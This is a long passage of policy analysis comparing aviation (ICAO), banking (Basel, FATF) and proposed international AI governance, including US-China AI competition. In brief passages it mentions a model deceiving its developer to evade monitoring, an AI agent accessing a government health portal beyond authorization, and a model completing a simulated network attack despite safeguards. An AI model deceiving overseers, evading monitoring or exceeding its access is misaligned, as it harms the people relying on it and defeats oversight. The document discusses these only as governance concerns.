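The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe how it adopts a standard in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024):

1. ICAO's Council, which consists of 36 governments, or its Assembly of all members proposes a safety problem for review.
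2. A commission of 19 specialists passes the problem to a panel of technical experts, who draft a standard.
3. The Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote.
4. Members have three months to object. Unless a majority disapproves, the standard takes effect about four months after the vote.
5. Each government writes the standard into its own law or notifies ICAO of a "difference", meaning a point on which its rules will depart from it. ICAO then tells all the other members.

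Governments that don't object to a proposed International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard are counted as consenting, so a few reluctant governments cannot block it. A government can opt out by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ, but it may lose access to foreign airspace, because other countries have to recognize its certificates for planes and crews only if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

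The whole process usually takes about two years, and a frontier AI company may release several generations of models in that time. ICAO is also much less effective when its members disagree about who should pay. Frustrated by ICAO's slow work on carbon emissions, the European Union drew up a trading scheme that would also cover foreign airlines. ICAO then negotiated a compromise, but China and Russia refused to join its voluntary phase, saying the targets were unfair to developing countries. A limit on AI capabilities would divide governments in much the same way, because it would cost some far more than others.

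### Audits and bans

ICAO audits governments and leaves them to inspect airlines. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws and can enforce them, and they publish any serious safety concern. ICAO cannot punish a country that does badly, but other governments can.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself and puts each country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards or Category 2 if it does not. In May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The FAA gave Mexico's regulator technical help and restored Category 1 in September 2023.

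The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* reports that the European Union's list of banned airlines contained 154 airlines in June 2026. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose governments did not oversee safety adequately, according to the European Commission's announcement, reproduced in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). An airline may therefore lose access to European airspace because of its regulator, which gives even a safe airline a reason to demand better oversight. The Commission adds that only 8 percent of Europeans say they would still book a flight with a listed airline.

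Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU's list of banned carriers from its creation in 2006 until June 2026. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, write that after an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from several countries trained Kyrgyz officials on site and helped them resolve a serious safety concern, but the EU ban lasted another decade. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the Kyrgyz regulator recently suspended the certificates of five local airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban. The prospect of access to European airspace can therefore persuade a government to act against its own companies, although in this case it took 20 years.

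The threat of losing access to airspace has little force against a country that has already lost it for other reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and the European Union closed their airspace to Russian airlines. Russia then registered hundreds of leased foreign planes at home, although many were still validly registered abroad and the Chicago Convention forbids double registration. ICAO published a serious safety concern, but it had little effect.

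### Learning without blame

Annex 13 to the convention, which ICAO first adopted in 1951, sets out how countries investigate accidents. The country where a plane crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the plane can each send a representative. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so it does not assign blame or liability. Authorities must also protect cockpit recordings and witness statements from most other uses.

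A mechanic who expects to go to prison for admitting a mistake may say nothing, and someone else may then repeat the mistake. Courts can still punish people and award damages, but they do so separately from the investigation. American law, for example, keeps the investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

Flying has become much safer since Annex 13 took effect. Barnett and Reig Torra's *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) estimates that a passenger's chance of being killed fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The fatal accident rate has continued to fall, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

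The numbers are so small that a single year's figures mean little. The table gives figures for scheduled commercial flights from ICAO (2025) and ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*.

| Year | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0.03 | 72 |
| 2024 | 10 | 0.27 | 296 |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.11 | 387 |

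Most of the deaths in 2025 came from the crash of an Air India flight in June. IATA (2026), the airlines' association, counts eight fatal accidents that year instead of four, probably because it includes more kinds of flights.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from common rules, because jet engines, radar and flight simulators also got better and would have saved lives under any treaty. The rules did help spread what investigators learned, but they don't guarantee prompt reports. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes the industry's concern that late investigations are holding back safety.

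### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that accepts another country's certificates relies on the judgment of that country's regulator. The United States and the European Union state in their aviation safety agreement that their rules are compatible enough for "reciprocal acceptance of approvals and findings of compliance". When the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, other regulators accepted much of its work after limited checks of their own.

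They assumed the FAA understood the airplane. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without making sure the FAA's certification staff knew, and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's employees. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

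On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators described repeated nose-down commands in a preliminary report within about a month, as Annex 13 asks. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a malfunction but let the plane keep flying, even though one of its own analyses estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The investigation had worked, but Annex 13 did not require anyone to ground the plane. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

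China and Indonesia grounded the plane the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on March 12, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. Canada and then the United States grounded it on March 13. ICAO could not have ordered a grounding, but each government could close its own airspace to the plane without waiting for US regulators to admit a mistake.

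Foreign regulators also became less willing to rely on the FAA. In November 2020, the FAA cleared a modified 737 MAX to fly. The European Union did its own review before clearing the plane in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on it until January 2023.

### Certifying countries for civilian AI

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for civilian AI. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, while national regulators would inspect companies. ICAO divides the work the same way, but AI adds another reason to leave inspections to national regulators, because international inspectors could learn a leading company's secrets and spread them.

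To earn a certificate, a country might have to license:

- the development and release of models whose training takes more than 10²⁴ calculations
- the companies that train such models
- data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies

A country with too few experts could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

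Certified countries would refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips. If a carmaker designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified country, it could not sell the cars in any certified country, so it would have a reason to switch models. The company that built the first model would lose a customer, and could win it back only by persuading its government to seek certification.

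In the strongest version, a country has to enforce these trade rules to keep its own certificate. Governments often fail to punish violators because each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this rule, they would have to make an effort to avoid punishing violators. But if one very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties linked to trade are more likely to achieve their aims. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because governments may accept trade penalties mainly in agreements they already want to keep. The proposal also needs agreement on minimum standards, which governments are still far from reaching. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that governments regulate similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else, including which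 models their rules cover. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical threshold.

The great powers' differing interests may be an even bigger obstacle. Trager and colleagues think these interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and suggest that a smaller group of countries could start without the others. Such a group would have limited influence over China, which has a huge domestic market and already faces American limits on chip sales. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new organizations, warns that people who draw comparisons with bodies founded decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed. Governments now adapt existing institutions more often than they create new ones.

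### Testing AI models like airplanes

In June 2026, Amodei called for a national regulator modeled on the FAA, which could supply the domestic half of such a system. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, who would see their unredacted risk reports and publish a review. A government agency could fine them, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One option would require the agency to go to court first.

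Independent evaluators would address part of what went wrong with the 737 MAX, when the regulator depended too much on the manufacturer. But companies might look for lenient ones, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate the evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies.

Deciding what tests a model has to pass is harder. Engineers can load an airplane's wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces wings meet in flight. Nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model will escape human control, and Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation is not yet a mature field. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar framework from OpenAI for describing how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure the risks.

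Finding a danger is also not enough if nobody has to act on it, as the months between the two 737 MAX crashes showed. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would create licensed auditors for frontier AI companies. Bullock (2026) supports much of the bill in *Congress Should Do Something* but notes that it leaves unclear what happens when an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate.

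Amodei himself doubts that the comparison to airplanes will last. He thinks the most powerful AI systems may soon be more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, and may then need stricter rules.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A plane crash is hard to hide and does limited damage, whereas an AI failure like the Medicare breach may leave evidence only in the developer's records. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would classify a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model did it to get around monitoring and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is a sensible way to learn from near misses, and protection from blame might encourage companies to keep and share records of them, provided independent investigators could examine those records too. But aviation became safe by learning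 from a great many crashes, and existential safety cannot be learned that way.

Regulators were able to ground every 737 MAX because airlines knew where each plane was, but regulators could not recall an AI model once it had been downloaded or stolen. A country's certificate would therefore be worth little if its companies could not keep their models secure.

Models that stay on a company's own computers are easier to control. An online service, unlike an airline, can usually start operating abroad without permission, but governments can still object afterward. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the service there and restored it about four weeks later with changes. A company's home government has even more power. Bullock recounts that on June 12, 2026, the United States used its export control laws to bar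 foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

The power to deny market access gives a government no direct control over models that companies use only internally. Banning OpenAI's products, for example, would not have kept its internal agent out of Australia's Medicare portal. The threat of a ban could still give OpenAI a reason to control its agents better, if it valued the Australian market enough.

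## Banking and common rules after cross-border failures

Bank regulators, like aviation regulators, decide which foreign companies may do business in their countries. They began writing rules together in the 1970s, after a fairly small German bank failed and disrupted payments in New York, London and Amsterdam. Most of the world has adopted these rules, although no treaty requires it.

### Herstatt and the missing dollars

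On June 26, 1974, the German banking supervisor withdrew the license of Herstatt Bank in Cologne, which had lost heavily in currency trading. Herstatt was only the country's 35th largest bank, according to *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015). The supervisor acted after business had closed in Germany, while it was still daytime in New York. Several banks had paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and never received the dollars they were due in return. American Banker's *Bankhaus Herstatt Icon of Systemic Risk* (2011) puts the losses of banks from New York to Singapore at about $620 million.

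The other banks then spread the trouble by taking sensible steps to protect themselves, which together nearly froze the system. New York banks held back payments until they had received enough money to cover them, and clearing continued until 1 a.m. on two or three days in a row. From July 1 they allowed one another to recall a payment the next morning, so a bank abroad could not be sure that it would keep money it had received. Bankers in London and the Netherlands asked the New York banks to stop. The London bank Schroders, which had been able to arrange a six-month loan within five minutes, now needed half a day.

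The German supervisor had no responsibility for any of this, and no other authority was responsible for Herstatt. That September the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, decided to create what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, it first met in February 1975 and that year produced the "Concordat", principles for dividing the supervision of banks' foreign branches between home and host countries so that no bank would escape supervision. The Concordat did not make any bank safer by itself, and governments gave up little under it. The problem of the missing dollars had no full remedy until 2002, when CLS Bank began completing currency trades only if both sides had paid.

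### What the 1988 accord required

The committee's first costly rule concerned capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes mainly from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. When loans go bad, the owners lose their money first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. The Basel Accord of July 1988 required internationally active banks to have capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Safer assets count for less in that total. Here is the calculation for a small bank with $100 million in assets.

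| Asset | Amount | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich countries' governments | $40 million | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to rich countries' banks | $10 million | 20% | $2 million |
| Home mortgages | $20 million | 50% | $10 million |
| Loans to companies | $30 million | 100% | $30 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $42 million |

The bank needed capital equal to eight percent of its $42 million in weighted assets, or $3.36 million. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. If the bank sold its government bonds and lent the $40 million to companies, its weighted assets would rise to $82 million and its required capital to $6.56 million.

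The 8 percent minimum was a compromise. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, a history of these rules, reports that the committee had considered 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987. It also cites the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote the standard history of the committee and found that most banks already had capital ratios of around 7 to 10 percent. So by Downs and colleagues' measure, the accord was shallow for many banks. It required more of French and Japanese banks, which had less capital.

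### Why no country wanted to go first

A bank with less capital can charge its customers less. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) compares two banks with $100 in assets each. Bank A has $5 of capital and Bank B has $2.50. If the owners of both want a 50 percent return, Bank A has to earn $2.50 and Bank B only $1.25. A government that raised capital requirements by itself would put its own banks in Bank A's position. Kapstein thinks governments had instead loosened their rules to give their banks an advantage, which he calls "competitive deregulation".

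American banks were in serious danger after Mexico and other Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts in 1982. The nine largest had lent the equivalent of 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. The International Monetary Fund needed more money to deal with the crisis, and Congress agreed to contribute $8.4 billion but wanted stricter capital rules for the banks in exchange. The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, so Congress linked the stricter rules to an international agreement.

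In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked the other central bank governors to accept a common minimum for bank capital of 5 percent of total assets, without risk weights. They refused. The Basel Committee kept working on ways to compare banks' capital, but progress was slow because countries defined capital so differently.

The United States and Britain then bypassed the committee and, after three months of talks, published a joint standard on January 8, 1987. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) expresses the hope that other countries will follow and does not openly threaten them. But any large international bank needed to operate in New York and London, and foreign banks needed permission from American or British regulators to open or buy banks there. The regulators could require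 applicants to meet the new standard. Japan's banks had a lot to lose because they controlled about an eighth of American banking assets.

Japan could comfortably stay out as long as no other countries shared a standard, but now staying out might keep its banks from growing abroad. The two governments had lowered *A*, the value of acting alone in the earlier account of pressure, without making the agreement itself more attractive. Japan joined later in 1987, and the whole committee agreed on a common framework that December.

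### Whether the accord solved a shared problem

Kapstein attributes the accord to a growing understanding of the risks in international banking and to American and British leadership. Bankers had invented instruments that national regulators could no longer follow, and a large failure anywhere could hurt everyone. He relies partly on interviews with Federal Reserve officials in early 1988, who knew the negotiations well but had a reason to describe their success as a service to the world.

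Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject this account. They argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about bank bailouts without harming American banks, and did this by shifting the cost to Japanese banks. In their view the accord brought no joint gains, and the other governments agreed only because the United States had used its "financial market power" to make it impossible to keep the old arrangements. Their best evidence is that Washington sought an international agreement only after Congress had asked for stricter rules and the banks had then complained about Japan. The other governments also rejected Volcker's plan in 1984, when they already knew about the debt crisis, and changed their minds after the Anglo-American deal.

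The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), which announced the deal, cited growing demands from international banks for similar rules. This fits both accounts, since a bank might want such rules either because it feared a rival's collapse or because rivals were undercutting it.

Oatley and Nabors are probably right about why the United States began the campaign, but the claim that nobody else gained is too strong. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* summarizes work by the historian Alexis Drach, who found that most European governments wanted their banks to have more capital anyway and were already trying to align their rules. Japan also won a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealized gains on their shares as supplementary capital. If the campaign was meant to take money from Japanese banks, it does not seem to have worked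 at first. John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that Japanese banks' shareholders gained during the negotiations.

A rule can reduce a shared danger and still favor the country that proposes it, but the two accounts differ on what would lead to the next agreement. If Kapstein is right, better knowledge of a danger should bring governments together, whereas if Oatley and Nabors are right, governments will wait until a powerful country's own companies complain.

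### How a club's standard spread, and where it failed

The 12 countries on the early committee accounted for roughly 90 percent of international banking, so a standard that suited them covered most of the business from the start. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it, although few had helped write it. Adopting it was a simple way for a small country to show foreign regulators and lenders that its banks were sound.

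Banks soon learned to satisfy the rule without becoming safer. The accord required the same capital for a loan to a very secure company as for a loan of the same size to a start-up deep in debt, so banks could earn more interest on the riskier loan without holding more capital. Banks could also turn their safest loans into securities and sell them, which reduced the capital they needed but left them with the riskier loans. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used in this way came to more than a quarter of the total assets of America's ten largest banks.

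He concludes that international rules may be more dangerous than national ones, because a government can correct its own mistake quickly, while correcting an international rule means waiting for every country. The replacement, Basel II, supports his point. The committee worked on it for almost six years before publishing it in June 2004. The new rules relied more on banks' own risk models, and countries were still introducing them when the next crisis began.

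### From Lehman Brothers to Basel III

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and banks around the world largely stopped lending to one another. Norman found that some of the behavior of 1974 returned, with British banks delaying payments to one another in the days before the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland. The bank's chairman told the finance minister that it could keep going for "a couple of hours, maybe".

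In April 2009 the leaders of the Group of 20, which includes China, India and Brazil, turned a small body called the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB watches for dangers across the financial system, coordinates the bodies that write standards and publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure would threaten the world economy. As Institutional Investor's *Higher Authorities* points out, the FSB has no legal authority and can only try to persuade governments.

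In September 2010, only two years after Lehman's failure, central bankers and supervisors announced higher capital minimums under the Basel Committee's new rules, Basel III. Under the old rules, a bank could hold as little as 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets in common equity, the most reliable kind of capital. The new minimum was 4.5 percent, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent that a bank could use in bad times if it cut its dividends. Basel III also required a bank to have enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a 30-day run, and limited its total borrowing regardless of how risky its assets were rated.

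The committee then began to check whether its members had adopted what they had agreed to. It reviewed every member between 2012 and 2016, and many corrected their rules during the process. In 2014 the reviewers rated the European Union "materially non-compliant". The EU faced no penalty, and some of the deviations the reviewers criticized are still in European law.

### Delay and dilution

The committee finished Basel III in 2017. The last part included an output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirements by using its own models. Members were due to apply it from 2022, but the committee moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic.

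American regulators did not propose their version until July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks had failed. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted to raise the largest banks' capital requirements by 19 percent, according to Banking Dive. After the banks campaigned fiercely against the plan, he reduced the increase to 9 percent. His successor, Michelle Bowman, started again, and in March 2026 the regulators issued what Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt, which lowers requirements.

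Barr, who was still on the Federal Reserve's board, cast the only vote against the bank capital proposal. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, counts more than 20 material points at which the proposal is weaker than the international standard. For trading risks, it drops the output floor and uses the result of the standard formula as a ceiling. He calculates that the proposal, together with looser stress tests and an earlier easing of the limit on borrowing, would reduce the capital the largest banks need by 6 percent, or $60 billion. He fears a "race to the bottom" as other countries respond.

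There is also a serious argument for loosening the rules. In a statement at the same meeting, the Federal Reserve (2026) noted that almost two decades had passed since the crisis and that some of the rules "may warrant recalibration". In remarks introducing the proposals, the Federal Reserve (2026) added that many requirements had restricted credit and pushed lending toward less regulated companies without making banks much safer. Risk that moves outside the banks can still harm them. The 6 percent reduction is also relative to the existing requirement, so a bank that had to hold $100 of capital would have to hold $94, far more than before 2008.

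The cuts are nearly complete. The looser borrowing limit took effect in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its changes to the stress tests on September 30. On December 1, Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote on the capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version of the last Basel III rules to 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The European Union has repeatedly put off its rules on trading risk for similar reasons. Nobody has left the agreement, but as in an assurance game, each party has less reason to be strict when another seems likely to defect.

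Barr (2026) blames forgetting for part of this. In his June speech, *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, he compares capital rules to insurance. As time passes without a crisis, people underestimate the chance of another, and the premium begins to look like a waste. He also describes the recent changes as the most significant deregulation of banks since the 2008 crisis.

Fading memory cannot be the whole explanation. Barr's own plan was weakened by half within 14 months, when the failures of 2023 were still recent, and the change of administration in 2025 brought in officials who already favored lighter rules. Memory probably matters most because it affects who follows what regulators do. Millions of angry voters watch right after a crisis, but fifteen years later the people who read a proposal on trading risk mostly work for banks.

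### Lists that work without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on governments in a different way, by publishing lists of those that fall short of its recommendations. The Group of Seven, a club of large rich democracies, created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing after the September 11 attacks in 2001. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its recommendations, which are not legally binding. Governments examine one another to check whether they do.

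The FATF's first list, in June 2000, named 15 countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands. By late 2006 all of them had changed enough for the FATF to remove them. The FATF now keeps a "gray list" of countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under close monitoring and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous, such as North Korea and Iran.

Most of the pressure comes from banks. A bank in Frankfurt that handles payments for a bank in a gray-listed country has to run extra checks and may face a large fine if it misses something. If the checks cost more than the business brings in, the Frankfurt bank may close the account. Importers in the listed country then find it harder to pay their suppliers, and they complain to their government.

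The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing led banks to move resources away from the listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that gray-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its economic output. This very large effect may be partly due to other problems in the listed countries, although Kida and Paetzold tried to account for these.

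Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms in more than 180 countries to set up companies for them. FATF standards call for such firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The FATF gave the United States its lowest grade on this subject in 2016 but never put it on its lists. The lists work best against countries that rely on foreign banks but are less important to those banks.

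### What carries over to AI

Banking offers some hope for common AI rules soon, because a standard can start with a few governments instead of nearly 200. Nearly all frontier AI companies are based in a few countries, and international banking was similarly concentrated. Two of those countries might be enough to start a common standard, as in 1987, but only if rivals needed access to their markets. China would be harder to bring in than Japan was, because Japan was an American ally whose banks were expanding in the United States.

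Any American proposal would also meet the suspicion that Oatley and Nabors describe. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether a safety standard was meant to protect people or American companies, much as American critics accuse those companies of regulatory capture. Japan's concession suggests one answer, which is to let the disadvantaged side help define what counts as meeting the standard.

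AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio. A regulator in Tokyo can compare a bank's capital ratio of 9 percent with the required 8 percent, but AI test results are much less stable, as the safety institutes' joint exercises showed. Even the capital ratio was easy to game, and AI companies would have similar reasons to train models that pass the required tests without being safer. A common AI standard would need frequent revision, but Basel II took longer to write than frontier models have been in wide use.

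A list of countries that supervise their AI companies badly might work faster than a treaty. Insurers, cloud providers and customers could respond to it on their own, as banks do to the Financial Action Task Force's gray list. Like the gray list, it would work least well against the countries that are hardest to stop doing business with, and these are also the countries with the most dangerous AI projects.

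The most worrying part of the comparison is that each step toward common rules followed a crisis. The committee was formed a few months after Herstatt failed, the 1988 capital accord followed the Latin American debt crisis, and Basel III followed Lehman's collapse. Each crisis drew attention to the problem, and the demands grew with the damage. Herstatt's failure led to a forum and some principles about who supervises whom, while governments accepted much stricter limits only after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. The 1988 accord is a partial exception, since the largest American banks came close to failing in the debt crisis but survived. A near miss can therefore be enough if everyone can see its size, as they could then from the banks' own accounts of how much they had lent.

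Financial regulators can learn from failures because economies recover, but no later rule could undo human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Smaller AI accidents might lead to better rules in time, but only if they happen first and are similar enough to the larger danger for people to learn how to prevent it.

Erosion of a rule is just as serious when the harm is irreversible. Suppose the chance of an irreversible AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year without a rule and 0.1 percent with one. Over 50 years, the total risk is about 39 percent without the rule and 5 percent with it. If governments adopt the rule but abandon it after ten years, the 50-year risk is 34 percent, so most of the benefit is lost. These numbers are only illustrative, but the strictest bank rules lasted about ten to twenty years before American regulators began to cut them back. An AI rule that worked would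 become harder to defend with each year that passed without a catastrophe, because its costs would be visible and nobody could point to the catastrophe it had prevented.

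## Forces that resist joint governance

Banks accepted common rules after each crisis and resisted them more as the crisis faded. Common rules for AI face resistance before anyone has adopted them, including from people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

### The fear of falling behind China

Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks a country can win either by building the freely available model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan to slow down threatens both.

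Amodei shares much of this fear. In September he argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. His reasons, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), were that Chinese developers would take the risks American ones were avoiding and that, if they escaped disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November he called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

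On this view, the size of a lead limits how much delay a country can accept without falling behind. If American companies are eight months ahead, a rule that delays only them by five months leaves them three months ahead, while a nine-month delay puts China a month ahead. Lifland's group forecast that the waiting periods Amodei proposes would cause a delay of up to about five months. A six-month lead would outlast that delay, but no lead would outlast an indefinite pause.

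Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that "lead" is a vague word. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, energy and engineers to produce drones, and China might use a slightly weaker model in many more places. He would ask instead whether a gap lets one side do something that the other cannot counter. That is a better question, and the answer probably depends on the capability. A few months' lead in designing drones may matter little, while the same lead in finding software flaws could matter a lot because attackers don't need factories to exploit them.

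Many safety rules would also shrink America's lead very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* examines the most discussed American bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They require the biggest companies to disclose documents such as the one setting out what their models may and may not do, which doesn't take months. This is a good answer to people who cite China as a reason to reject all regulation, but it doesn't apply to waiting periods, which are meant to cause delay.

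### How large the American lead is

If the lead limits how far democracies can slow down, its size matters, and estimates varied widely during 2026. Some measure the gap in months and others in test scores:

- Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence.
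- Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).
- Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) is an interview with Chris McGuire, a senior fellow there.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) comes from Chinese state media.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, considers the effect of new American restrictions.

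| 2026 | Source | What it covers | How far China is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall capability | About 8 months |
| June | ChinaTechNews | Top models' performance | 6 percent, down from 9 in May |
| July | Clark | Two Chinese open models, narrow hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| July | Council on Foreign Relations | Overall position | 6 to 8 months |
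| October | China Daily | Top models' performance | About 3 percent |
| November | Ahmed | Possible gap after the restrictions | Up to 9 months |

The small percentages can be consistent with the long gaps in months, because when models get nearly everything right on a test, a difference of 3 percent can take many months to close.

The apparent gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the test. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building website interfaces. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that this reset the race overnight. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into an attack, K3 never became able to run arbitrary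 code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

K3 was therefore close in web design and far behind in hacking, and the hacking result is more relevant to national security. But a model that is behind can still be dangerous. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

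A lead of six to eight months fits most of this evidence. This estimate covers only released models, and companies on both sides may have better ones that outsiders have not tested.

The lead also depends on how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. McGuire recounts that the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had illicitly obtained from American models. If Chinese developers copy frontier American models, they will also slow down when American companies do. The essay *America First* suggests that American companies might therefore be able to slow down together without losing their lead. Suppose they slow by four months and China, with less to copy, slows by two. The lead then shrinks by only two months, and Amodei's limit allows a slowdown twice as long. The essay describes this as speculation and proposes measuring how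 much of each foreign release derives from American models.

### Chip controls and the security dilemma

Amodei wants to enlarge the budget by slowing China down. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their large advantage in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites the paper's forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

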